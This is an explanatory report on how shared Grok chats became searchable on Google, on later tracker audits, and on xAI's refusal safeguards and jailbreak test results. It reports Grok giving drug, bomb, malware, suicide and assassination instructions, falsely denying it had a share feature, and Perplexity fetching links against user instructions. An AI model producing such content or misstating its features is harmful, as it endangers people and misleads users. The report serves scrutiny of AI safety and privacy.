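# How shared Grok conversations became searchable on Google in August 2025

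## What was found in August 2025, and who found it

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. In August 2025 journalists reported that Google's search results included several hundred thousand conversations between Grok and its users. Those users had pressed a "share" button, which creates a link to send to other people. xAI put the shared conversations on public web pages, and search engines indexed them. Some conversations contained medical questions, names and at least one password. In some, Grok gave instructions for making drugs and bombs and for carrying out an assassination.

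Musk said he wanted a "truth seeking" AI with a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune (2026). The security company Malwarebytes, in *Grok chats show up in Google searches* (2025), dates Grok's launch to November 2023. People use Grok on its own website and inside X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and xAI was renamed SpaceXAI later that year, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*.

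A share link is a web address that opens a copy of one conversation. Grok creates the address when a user presses "share", and the user can then paste it into an email, a text message or a post. Anyone who has the address can open the page.

A search engine answers queries from its index, a stored collection of pages that programs called crawlers have already fetched. Adding a page to that collection is called indexing. Before a shared chat is indexed, mainly people who already have its link can find it. Afterwards, a stranger can come across it by searching for a few words it contains.

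### From the first warnings to the August reports

Forbes broke the story, but people on X had been warning since at least January 2025 that Grok chats were turning up in Google, according to PC Gamer's *Despite Grok's claims to the contrary, over 370,000 xAI conversations*. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly shared conversations from five chatbots, and its earliest Grok examples date from December 2024. If Grok's share button was introduced around then, Google was indexing shared chats almost from the start.

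At the beginning of August, while OpenAI was dealing with a similar exposure of ChatGPT conversations, Grok incorrectly posted on X that it had no such sharing function. PC Gamer's writer later found Grok chats in Google dated 10 August, nine days after the post. A chatbot's description of its own features is generated text and can be inaccurate.

Iain Martin and Emily Baker-White published their report in Forbes on 20 August 2025. They found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations and that Bing and DuckDuckGo listed them too. When users pressed "share", Grok published the conversation on its website without warning them that this would make it searchable.

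The next day, Thursday 21 August, the BBC ran its own Google search and reported nearly 300,000 chats in *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reprinted the story on Friday. Also on Thursday, the search marketer Tamara (2025) posted the query that brought up the chats in *Google is indexing shared Grok conversations*. She noted that some results were only a day old, so Google was evidently still adding new ones when the Forbes story came out.

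Fortune followed that Friday with *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), which relied on Forbes for the total. Fortune also read some of the transcripts itself.

Much of the other coverage that week repeated Forbes, but the BBC, Fortune, PC Gamer and Tamara looked for themselves and all found Grok chats in Google. The exposure is therefore well established. There is less evidence about what users expected the button to do, because it comes only from Forbes's interviews.

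### What the two counts measure

The difference between the two figures, 370,000 on one day and nearly 300,000 on the next, does not show that some 70,000 pages disappeared overnight.

Only Google can see its whole index, so outsiders who want to count pages of a certain kind have to run a search and rely on the total Google reports. They usually restrict the search to one part of a website, here the part of Grok's site that holds shared chats. The total is Google's estimate and can be too high or too low. On its help page for this kind of search, *site*, Google warns that the results may not include every indexed address and that people should keep this in mind when counting a site's pages.

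Google's estimates of the number of results can be badly off. *A difference of a factor of 70,000*, a New York University paper, describes a Google search for a quoted phrase on 1 January 2015. The first page of results gave an estimate of about 2,840,000 matches. By the fourth page the estimate had fallen to about 37, and Google had returned 40 results. That was a different type of search, ten years earlier, and there is no reason to suppose that the Grok figures were wrong by nearly as much, but a gap of a fifth between two such estimates is unremarkable.

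There is no other sign of a mass removal between Wednesday and Thursday. Tamara was seeing fresh results on Thursday, and MediaPost's *Search Found Indexing Grok Chats Too, Same Mistakes As ChatGPT* described shared chats as still open to indexing. "Hundreds of thousands" is probably as precise as the evidence allows. Forbes and the BBC roughly agree, but this is weaker support than it looks because both took their figures from the same tool.

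The figures also don't directly measure how many people were affected, because they are counts of pages. One person can share fifty conversations, and a conversation can expose someone who has never used Grok if the user typed in that person's name and troubles. No outlet published an estimate of how many people shared the conversations or how many were named in them.

As a count of shared chats, the total is probably too low. Google does not index every page it processes, and where it finds several pages with similar content it groups them and picks one to represent the group. Bing and DuckDuckGo keep their own results, for which nobody gave a number. (Nolan wrote of 370,000 chats indexed by "search engines", but the BBC attributes Forbes's count to Google alone.)

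The reports describe pages created when users pressed the share button, and none documents an unshared conversation appearing on Google. The 370,000 figure therefore doesn't measure how much people use Grok, and the episode was not a breach of xAI's stored conversations.

### What the pages contained

Many of the conversations were mundane. Users had asked Grok to draft tweets, summarise the news and come up with business ideas. The BBC saw requests for weight-loss meal plans and for a secure password, which anyone could then read on the public page.

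No journalist tried to sort all of the several hundred thousand transcripts by subject, which would probably have been impossible in a few days. Yan and colleagues came closest to a systematic analysis. They searched the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, for addresses in the format of Grok's share links, and ended up with 14,415 conversations in 54 languages, dated between December 2024 and October 2025. They then used a language model to sort each user message by purpose. Nearly 43 percent of the messages to Grok sought information and about 11 percent asked for help with writing. Another 4 percent, approximately, concerned images and other media, the highest share among the five chatbots.

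These percentages are approximate, since the model sorted correctly only 82 percent of the 100 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand. The collection also differs from the set of pages that Google held, though the two presumably overlap. Yan and colleagues think users probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. If so, private material is less common in shared chats than in Grok conversations generally.

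The conversations still included plenty of sensitive material. Martin and Baker-White read some in which users asked intimate questions about medicine and psychology, and others that revealed a name, personal details and at least one password. heise online's *Private chats with Grok can be found publicly via Google* lists sexuality among the topics, and Nolan mentions business details. Nolan puts the number of sensitive prompts in the hundreds but does not explain the figure. It is best taken as a rough estimate of what reporters had seen, since nobody had read more than a small part of the set.

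MediaPost reported that images, spreadsheets and other documents that some users had given Grok could also be found through search engines. This widened the exposure considerably, because a spreadsheet can hold far more about other people than anyone would type into a chat. Users most likely pasted whole documents into some messages too. In the collection of Yan and colleagues, the average message to Grok is 179 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the standard deviation is close to 7,000, which means that a few messages were enormous.

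The BBC and Malwarebytes both point out that a shared transcript may hide who owns the account while the prompts still identify someone. A request to improve a covering letter, for instance, tends to include the applicant's name, employer and town. Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, telephone numbers, email addresses and card numbers from their collection before releasing it. Judging by what the reporters could read, the pages in Google had not been cleaned in any comparable way.

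Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the BBC that leaked chatbot conversations had revealed full names, locations and details of people's mental health, businesses and relationships. He was speaking of chatbots in general rather than the Grok pages specifically. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected that nobody had told users that shared chats would appear in search results, a complaint that applies to the 370,000 pages whether or not their contents were harmful.

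### Two people who had pressed the button

Forbes identified and contacted two users whose chats were in Google. Neither had known that the conversations were public.

Andrew Clifford, a British journalist, had used Grok to draft tweets. According to eWeek's *Grok AI’s Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025), he told Forbes that he would be "a bit peeved", but that the chats contained nothing that should not have been there. By then he had switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot, though eWeek does not say that he switched because of the exposure.

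Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had used Grok's share button to pass chats to his team. He told Forbes that he was surprised to find Google listing them "despite no warnings of it". Landymore's *A Huge Number of Grok AI Chats Just Leaked* gives a fuller version of the quotation, in which Lambert adds that the recent trouble over ChatGPT made this even more surprising.

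Two people are too few to show how most users understood the button, and Forbes may have left out others who knew what it did because their accounts were less interesting. But Lambert works on language models for a living and had followed the ChatGPT affair. If he misread the button, it is hard to blame the misunderstanding on carelessness or inexperience. Nolan reports that Grok's share function carried no disclaimer, so Lambert could not have learned otherwise from the screen.

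### Chats written for Google to find

Some of the people who created the indexed pages wanted them to appear in search results. Forbes found marketers on LinkedIn and on BlackHatWorld, a forum for search-engine tricks, discussing how to use shared Grok chats to promote businesses. The attraction is that each shared chat becomes a web page with its own address on a well-known company's website, and the user has considerable control over what it says. A business could script a conversation that mentions its product next to the words its customers search for, or that links to its site, and then share it.

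At least one company seems to have used Grok to change the results of a Google search for a service that writes PhD dissertations for its customers. Satish Kumar, who runs the search marketing firm Pyrite Technologies, showed Forbes how the company had done it. "People are actively using tactics to push these pages into Google's index," he said, in a remark Landymore repeats.

How well the trick works is uncertain. Nolan thinks such pages might help a business rank somewhat higher on Google, but that Google might also treat them as spam and rank the business lower. Kumar gives only one example, and he sells search marketing himself.

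The total of 370,000 includes planted chats as well as private medical questions, whether or not the planted ones achieve their purpose, and nobody has worked out how many were planted. The BBC also saw transcripts in which users were testing what Grok could be made to say, and some of those users may have shared the results to show them off. The number of people exposed against their wishes is therefore smaller than the headline figure suggests, but no published evidence shows by how much.

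## How a shared link became a search result

Grok put each shared chat at an address under grok.com/share and showed the user only a notice that it had copied the link. The page opened without a login because the people who receive a link may not have a Grok account.

A crawler requests a page much as a browser does, and the server sends it what any visitor without an account would get. Whether a shared chat appeared in Google therefore depended on whether a crawler found its address and whether xAI had asked search engines not to crawl or index the page.

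The shared page holds the whole conversation, which may include much more than the answer the user wanted to pass on. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini in *Chatbot Confessions*. They judged that about 8 percent disclosed private data in a way that posed a privacy risk, and conversations of more than 15,000 characters did so 2.5 times as often as short ones. These rates are rough, because a language model did most of the sorting and reached 77.5 percent accuracy against expert labels. The collection contains no Grok chats, but Grok's share links work in much the same way.

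### How the crawlers got the addresses

Crawlers find most new pages by following links on pages they have already visited. If someone posts a share link on X, on a forum or in a blog, a crawler that visits the post can find the address. Site owners can also give search engines a list of addresses to visit.

Some Grok links certainly reached Google through public posts, because marketers wanted them in its search results. It is not known how Google found several hundred thousand of them. Its crawler is very unlikely to have guessed the addresses, since each contains a long identifier and random attempts would almost never hit a real one.

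In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said that share links appear in search only if people post them where crawlers can reach them, and that links sent in private messages stay out, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*. The same could be true of most Grok links, because Grok is built into X and people often post its answers there.

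The two users Forbes interviewed don't fit this explanation well. Lambert had shared chats with his team, and Clifford had used Grok to draft tweets, so he had little obvious reason to publish the chat itself. Either may have posted a link somewhere public and forgotten it, or a recipient may have posted it. Google may instead have had another source of addresses, but only xAI or Google could say.

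### Two controls that can cancel each other out

A site owner has two main tools for keeping public pages out of search results. One is robots.txt, a file that lists the addresses crawlers should not fetch. The other is noindex, an instruction not to list a page in search results. The owner puts noindex in the page's code or in the header, which is technical information the server sends with the page.

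The two tools act at different moments. A crawler checks robots.txt before it requests a page, but it can only read a noindex instruction after the server has responded. Suppose that a user has shared a chat in which Grok improves a job application to a hospital, and that a friend has posted the link on a public forum. Google's crawler now knows the address. What a search can show depends on the combination of controls:

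| robots.txt blocks the page | Page carries noindex | What the crawler does | What can appear in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fetches and reads the page | The text: a search for the hospital's name may bring up the chat |
| No | Yes | Fetches the page and finds the instruction | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Does not fetch the page | The bare address, without the text |
| Yes | Yes | Does not fetch the page, so never finds the instruction | The bare address, without the text |

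Blocking Google from crawling a page also stops it from reading the page's noindex instruction. Search Engine Journal found both the block and the instruction on Claude's share pages on 27 July 2026, just after some of those pages had turned up in Google. Martin Splitt of Google advises site owners not to use both on the same page, and his colleague John Mueller recommends noindex for keeping a page out of results.

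A search result that shows only a conversation's address reveals less than a full listing, because nobody can find it by searching for a name or an illness mentioned in the chat. It can still do harm because anyone who clicks on it opens the whole conversation, and a search restricted to the share section of a site can bring up many such addresses at once.

Reports in August 2025 said that Grok's share pages lacked noindex. They did not establish whether robots.txt blocked the pages, but the search results suggest that it did not. Kumar's example of a company that used Grok chats to change Google's results also suggests this, since Google can hardly rank a page for words that its crawler has never read. If the crawler had read those pages, a noindex instruction would have kept them out of the results. Grok's pages, or at least the ones people found by their contents, therefore had neither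 control when Google fetched them.

xAI could have prevented this with a noindex header on every shared page and no robots.txt block. Share links would have worked exactly as before for anyone who received one. Google's own position is that it follows whatever controls site owners set. Both tools are requests, however, and a program that collects web pages for some other purpose can ignore them. Only a login or some other access check actually stops a stranger who has the address.

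### What revoking a link does

Grok has a page where users can see and revoke their share links. A revoked link no longer opens the conversation, but revoking it doesn't directly change Google's own record of the page.

Google normally drops a dead page after its crawler returns and finds it gone. Until then, the listing can stay up, sometimes with a few lines of the text. Adding a robots.txt block can delay removal because it stops the crawler from checking whether the page still exists. Search Engine Journal notes that blocking an address does not remove a page Google has already indexed. Users also can't control the headers that a chatbot company's server sends.

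Web archives are a harder problem because an archive stores its own copy of a page, which remains after the original closes. ShareChat found its Grok chats through the Internet Archive. In August 2025, Mollaeefar and colleagues gathered 102,627 chats from the other three services, all of which search engines had indexed and public archives had preserved. A user who revokes a Grok link today would have to find out which archives hold a copy and approach each one separately.

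### The 2026 audits of trackers

Companies other than search engines also obtained addresses of Grok chats. Many websites include trackers, which are third-party code that reports visits and page details to an advertising or analytics company. The details usually include the page's address and title. On a shop's website, these might reveal that someone looked at running shoes. A chatbot typically titles each conversation with a summary of what the user asked, so the same report can reveal a diagnosis or a debt.

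*Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (IMDEA Networks, 4 May 2026) presents a first audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. Researchers at the Madrid institute recorded the data that left the browser as they varied the account type, cookie choice and privacy mode.

A larger study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), followed in September. It examined nine services on the web and eight Android apps. All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the web versions and three of the apps passed on material from the conversations, such as addresses, titles or prompts.

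*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests that were all run in Spain in May 2026, with prompts modelled on a person asking about a medical condition. The team tried ignoring the cookie banner, rejecting non-essential cookies and accepting everything, and compared guests with free and paying users. They analysed each configuration only once because pilot runs had given the same result every time. A single run is reasonable for software that behaves predictably, but it could miss a tracker that a company switches on for only some visitors.

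#### Who could open a Grok chat

In both audits, Grok had unusually open settings. ChatGPT and Claude kept signed-in users' conversations private unless the users chose to share them. On Grok, anyone with a conversation's address could read it by default. Users with accounts could restrict access, but chats by people who weren't signed in were always public.

By this account, a Grok chat could be open to strangers before its user had pressed "share", a wider exposure than Forbes reported in 2025. Unshared chats were not necessarily in Google, because a crawler would still have needed their addresses. Changing the account setting later did not close links that the user had already shared. The user had to revoke them chat by chat.

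#### What the trackers received

The May audit recorded several kinds of transmission from Grok's website:

| Recipient | What it received | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google's analytics and advertising services | Address and title of the conversation | Any cookie choice |
| Meta | Address, title and a Meta cookie | Only after the user accepted non-essential cookies |
| TikTok | Address, title, a TikTok cookie and a hashed email address | Only after the user accepted non-essential cookies |
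| TikTok, from shared pages | A picture of the conversation and the text of a message | Only after the user accepted non-essential cookies |

The picture and the message text came from link previews. When someone pastes a link into a messaging app, the app often shows a small preview built from information in the page's code. For each shared chat, Grok generated a preview image of the conversation and put the words of a message into the image's text description. TikTok's tracker collected that information, among other data. The image had its own public address, which anyone with the share link could work out.

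A hashed email address has been turned into a string of characters by a formula. It can still be identified, because the same address always gives the same string. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that an advertising company can compute the string for every address it already knows and look for a match. The company could then connect a chat's title to an existing advertising profile.

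If the user had accepted cookies, Grok's site also sent the address and title to a server after three messages in a session, and that server passed them on to Meta and TikTok. No ad blocker could stop the server from doing this, because ad blockers work only inside the user's browser.

Rejecting cookies would therefore have kept Grok users' data from Meta and TikTok, but not from Google. Rijo reports that across all nine services, 80.8 percent of third-party services stayed active after the user rejected cookies. Grok's Android app was a better choice in this respect, since *KI-Chatbots* (Wannenmacher, 2026) lists no comparable transmissions from it.

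Accounts of the September study differ on who received the contents of shared Grok pages. Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, lists Google, Meta and TikTok as recipients of the screenshot and the latest prompt, while Cornelißen lists only Meta and TikTok. The May audit had already identified TikTok as a recipient.

#### Did anyone read the chats?

The researchers showed that the companies receiving the links had the means to read the conversations, but say they have no evidence that any did. The audits measured only what was sent, so they do not show whether addresses that reached Google's analytics service also reached its search crawler.

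In one suggestive experiment, the team placed test links inside Grok conversations to see whether anyone would open them. According to Cornelißen, the links received 70 visits over the following hours and days, from 70 different IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) in 14 countries. Something had evidently processed the text of those chats and followed the links. Cornelißen does not identify the visitors, and they may not have been trackers. Perplexity repeatedly fetched test links from its own users' chats, even when the prompt forbade it, so Grok's own software may have made some of the 70 visits.

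In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner thinks that the May report was more dramatic than its evidence justified. Trackers received addresses, titles and identifiers from ChatGPT and Claude, but the address alone would not have let them open a private chat. ndurner calls this a data privacy concern and objects to the idea that those two assistants were "leaking your conversations". The criticism is fair, but ndurner names Grok and some configurations of Perplexity as the only cases in which a leaked address could give access to the conversation.

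#### Two other measurements

Two American teams tested Grok in 2026 and saw less than the Madrid researchers did, partly because they tested different things.

For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots and recorded the traffic until the answer was complete. A third party received an identifier for the Grok chat, but not the prompt or keywords from it. The team found no content or identity data going to third parties in Grok's private mode. They never opened a shared page, so they could not have seen the preview image. A single-prompt session can also miss titles, because the chatbot often writes the title after the trackers have sent their first report.

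Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, avoided that problem by starting two chats and switching between them. Working from the eastern United States between 6 and 20 May 2026, they tested 42 platforms and accepted all cookies. Grok sent conversation titles to Google, but they did not see it send the user's email address to any tracker, even in hashed form. The Madrid team had recorded a hashed address going to TikTok. The results may differ because companies often load different trackers in different countries, or because xAI was changing the site at the time.

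By the time Bekos and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment, Grok no longer had the trackers that had been collecting conversation titles. They confirmed this before submitting their paper. The Madrid researchers had told xAI about their findings on 17 April, before the trackers were removed, but nothing shows that their message prompted the removal. Cornelißen reports that xAI never replied to them and that Grok's conversation links were still public on 10 September 2026.

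## What the transcripts show about when Grok refuses

The Forbes article *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reports that Grok gave users instructions for making illegal drugs such as fentanyl and methamphetamine, building a bomb and writing malware. Grok also described methods of suicide and drew up a detailed plan to assassinate Elon Musk. Martin does not say whether a chemist or an explosives expert checked any of the instructions, and chatbots make technical mistakes, so some may not have worked.

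xAI's usage rules forbid much of this. In the wording that Forbes quotes, users may not promote "critically harming human life" or "develop bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". The assassination plan and the suicide methods plausibly fall under the first clause, and so does the bomb. Neither clause mentions drugs or malware, though Forbes quotes only part of the policy.

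These rules bind users, who accept the usage policy when they use Grok, according to the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the name xAI was using by October 2026. Someone who asks for help with a bomb breaks the rules even if Grok declines. Whether Grok declines depends on its training and on the safeguards xAI builds around it.

### The safeguards in Grok 4

Grok 4 was xAI's newest model when the Forbes report came out. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes a refusal policy, a warning against jailbreaks and input filters.

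The refusal policy is part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives before the user's first message. Under this policy, Grok should decline requests that show clear intent to do something that threatens severe, imminent harm to others. Examples include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking, with extra emphasis on cyber weapons and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI observed Grok 4 working through the policy in its reasoning before it answered, and the model refused far more harmful requests with the policy than without it.

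A jailbreak is wording meant to make a model answer requests it is supposed to refuse. xAI found that jailbreaks succeeded much less often when it warned Grok about them in the system prompt.

The input filters are separate models that check requests and reject certain classes of them. The card names biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Setting the policy and the filters against the Forbes findings gives this picture:

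| What Grok provided | Refusal policy | Input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-making instructions | Not named, though the list of crimes is open-ended | None listed |
| Bomb-making instructions | Covered as violent crime, if the intent is clear | None listed |
| Malware | Covered as hacking | None; xAI considered the policy sufficient |
| Suicide methods | Not clearly covered, since the policy concerns harm to others | Self-harm filter |
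| Assassination plan | Covered as violent crime | None listed |

The jailbreak warning applied to every subject, but four of the five categories had no separate filter, so for those xAI relied on Grok to follow its instructions. Drugs had the weakest documented protection. Suicide methods did have a filter, so if Grok 4 wrote those answers after xAI installed it, the filter missed them.

xAI instructs Grok to refuse only when the user's intent is clear, explaining that a model has little context and often can't distinguish malice from curiosity. Grok might therefore be following this policy when it answers someone who asks how a drug is made and gives no reason. Forbes did not publish the users' prompts, so readers can't tell which of the dangerous answers violated the policy.

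### What xAI's tests found

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the company had committed itself to being transparent about its models' capabilities and risks. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". The card that eventually appeared is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release and the same day as the Forbes report. No evidence connects the two.

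To measure refusals, xAI wrote requests that showed clear criminal intent and translated them, producing thousands of prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. It used another model to check whether Grok had refused. The resulting answer rate is the share of requests that Grok answered when it should have refused, so a lower rate is safer.

Grok 4 Web, the consumer version, had an answer rate of 0.00, which rose to 0.01 with a jailbreak added to the user's message. The version for software developers scored 0.00 in both cases, and 0.01 when the jailbreak was in the system prompt, which developers can write themselves. It did worse on AgentHarm, a public test that gives a model tools and malicious tasks to carry out, with an answer rate of 0.14 even without jailbreaks.

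Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the company had mistakenly run only the English prompts for its earlier cards, an error it noticed while testing the new model. The mistake affects the Grok 4 results and presumably also those in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), since both cards used the same set of requests. When xAI ran the prompts in all six languages on Grok 4.1, the answer rate was 0.07 for the version that reasons first and 0.05 for the version that replies directly. xAI warns against comparing these rates with the earlier ones because the prompts differ. Grok 4's rate of 0.00 covers only requests in English, while many of the shared chats were in other languages.

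### Whether the card and the transcripts conflict

Bomb instructions on a public page don't necessarily contradict an answer rate of 0.00. They would only if Grok 4 had written many of the dangerous answers, and had done so in reply to the kind of request that xAI tested. The Forbes report doesn't establish either point.

The dangerous chats may instead have come from older models. Shared Grok chats go back at least to December 2024, more than eight months, and Grok 4 was available for only the last six weeks of that period. In the Grok 4 card, xAI admits that previous generations of Grok were willing to "facilitate serious criminal activity". Forbes doesn't say when the dangerous chats took place or which model wrote them. Even chats with the same model may have run under different instructions, because xAI was changing the system prompt that summer. According to Nolan, xAI changed it after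 Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

Yan and colleagues extracted the time of each message and the model version from shared Grok pages, so anyone who still has copies of the dangerous chats could probably check which version produced them.

How a user makes a request also affects whether Grok refuses it. xAI's refusal test uses single messages, while the Grok conversations in ShareChat average 3.7 turns. Over several turns, a user can start with harmless questions, present the request as part of a story or rephrase it after a refusal.

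xAI later tried something closer to this. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an automated tool built detailed scenarios that put pressure on a model to misbehave. Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19 percent of the chat scenarios. These were designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the figure is no estimate of how often Grok helped real users. It does show that a model with a nearly perfect score on single requests can still fail often when the approach is more elaborate. This is the best reason to think that the card and the transcripts are both accurate, even if Grok 4 wrote some of the dangerous answers.

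Some of the chats about drugs and bombs were probably tests of Grok. Martin thinks security engineers, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and trust and safety staff likely started some of them. Testers try many wordings and are most likely to share the ones that work. Their chats are evidence that Grok could produce the material, but they are poor evidence of how often it did so for other users.

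### Why a few transcripts cannot give a rate

We can learn little about how often Grok answers harmful requests from a handful of dangerous chats. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the 370,000 indexed chats, or 3,700, contained a clearly harmful request. Google would have indexed 37 dangerous transcripts if Grok answered 1 percent of those requests, and 1,850 if it answered half. A reporter who searched for the name of a drug could have found five dangerous chats in either case.

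The card rounds to two decimal places, so the true rate behind the published 0.00 could be just under 0.5 percent. In this example, that would mean as many as 18 dangerous transcripts.

Forbes reported dangerous answers from Grok, but neither Forbes nor any other outlet published a count of refusals. Estimating how often Grok refuses would require counting both answers and refusals in a random sample of chats with clearly harmful requests.

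Outsiders can rarely make such a count because most chats are private, but anyone could read the indexed ones. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says that third-party reports of misuse are less useful for chatbots than for social media, where more people can see what users do.

### What ShareChat and Microsoft add

Yan and colleagues ran two automatic detectors over the messages from all five chatbots in ShareChat, the collection of shared chats from the Internet Archive. OpenAI's moderation tool flags content that may break usage rules, and the Detoxify model scores text for toxicity.

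| Chatbot | Replies flagged by OpenAI's tool | Replies flagged by Detoxify | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 6.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini | 3.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 3.1% | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Perplexity | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| All five | 3.2% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

By OpenAI's measure, Grok's replies were flagged about twice as often as average. Detoxify ranked Claude first and Grok second, but that ranking is less certain because there were only 946 Claude conversations.

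Users account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. On every platform, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, and OpenAI's tool flagged messages from Grok's users at the highest rate. However, the tool flagged Grok's replies more than one and a half times as often as Grok users' messages, while it flagged ChatGPT's replies about as often as ChatGPT users' messages.

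The toxicity rates suggest that Grok's shared replies were cruder or more explicit than those of most other chatbots, but they can't show that Grok refused fewer dangerous requests. A toxicity detector may flag an insult, a sex scene or a violent short story, none of which teaches anyone to do harm, and it may miss polite instructions for making a drug because their tone isn't toxic.

The sample is also self-selected, because users chose which chats to share. Someone planning a real bombing would have good reason not to share the conversation, while someone who had tricked Grok into a shocking answer might be keen to. It therefore isn't clear whether harmful chats are rarer or more common in the collection than in ordinary use. The balance may also vary between platforms, which weakens any comparison between them.

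Microsoft's assessment avoids this problem because it comes from deliberate testing. Microsoft offers Grok 4 to business customers through Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft's product page, *Grok 4* (2025), reports that the model tested as "less aligned" than the others the company had evaluated and offered through Azure. Grok 4 carried a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

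Microsoft has little reason to disparage a product it sells, so its warning deserves some weight. But the warning doesn't directly contradict xAI's figures. Microsoft advises customers to add their own safety instructions and content filter, and it doesn't say whether its testers used xAI's refusal policy. If they didn't, they tested Grok 4 without the safeguard that xAI's results depended on most.

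### Later versions of Grok

xAI has published several more cards since, but the changes in its tests make it hard to follow a trend. In the table, a range covers two configurations of the same model.

| Model and date of card | Harmful requests answered | Answered under jailbreaks | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Web, August 2025 | 0% | 1% | Clear intent; English only, by mistake |
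| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 5–7% | 0–2% | Six languages |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 1–2% | Six languages |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.73% | Intent from clear to well hidden; jailbreaks over one or several messages |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04% | Much as for Grok 4.5, with jailbreaks split into separate tests |

Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests under jailbreaks than without them, probably because xAI counted only cases in which the jailbreak made the model answer something it had previously refused.

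The rise from 0 to 1.1 percent between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 does not necessarily mean that safety declined either. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes requests whose intent is well hidden, which are harder to recognise and closer to what a cautious wrongdoer would type.

Newer Grok models have done better on some misuse tests and worse on others. Grok 4.20 complied with misuse in 14 percent of xAI's chat scenarios, down from 33 percent for Grok 4.1. But its answer rate on AgentHarm was 30 percent, about twice that of Grok 4, and xAI found it more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. The model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 contain no AgentHarm result.

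SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives the most recent detailed figures. The 0.04 percent in the table is for standard jailbreaks. Grok 4.6 also complied with 1.0 percent of jailbreaks carried out over longer conversations, a weakness that the 2025 refusal tests could not have detected. On StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, it complied with 3.9 percent of requests, compared with 1.5 percent for Grok 4.5.

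Two of the categories that Forbes reported now have their own tests. On HackerBench, the company's internal cybersecurity test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of the requests that were harmful or could serve both attack and defence. It failed the self-harm test in 0.84 percent of cases, up from 0.50 percent for Grok 4.5. The self-harm test is fairly strict, because a model also fails if it refuses without pointing the user to help, or if it misses a hint that someone is in crisis. The card gives no separate results for drug-making, conventional bombs or assassination.

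The self-harm figures look much better than the findings of an earlier outside assessment. *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026), published in January by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. The assessment predates Grok 4.5 and 4.6, so the model may have improved since. But SpaceXAI had not yet added Grok 4.6 to Grok's website or mobile apps when it published the model's card, so the figures didn't describe what most people using the chatbot would have encountered.

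Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September 2026. SpaceX says the model set records for blocking malicious requests on HackerBench and on LatchBio, a biology test (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

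## How xAI responded, and what other companies did

On 1 August 2025, nearly three weeks before the Forbes report, Elon Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to ChatGPT. OpenAI had just removed an option that let ChatGPT users make shared chats visible to search engines. According to AINews, Grok's X account posted that Grok had "no such sharing feature" and made privacy a priority. Musk quoted the post and added "Grok ftw" ("for the win").

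The post was wrong, as earlier warnings on X had shown. PC Gamer suggests that Musk didn't know, but he ran xAI, and anyone who believed him had less reason to be careful with Grok than with ChatGPT.

### xAI's silence

Martin sent xAI a detailed request for comment and got no reply. Two days later, Nolan wrote that the company had not immediately responded to Fortune either. The Madrid researchers who audited Grok's trackers had heard nothing from xAI when they published their findings on a web page called LeakyLM in May 2026.

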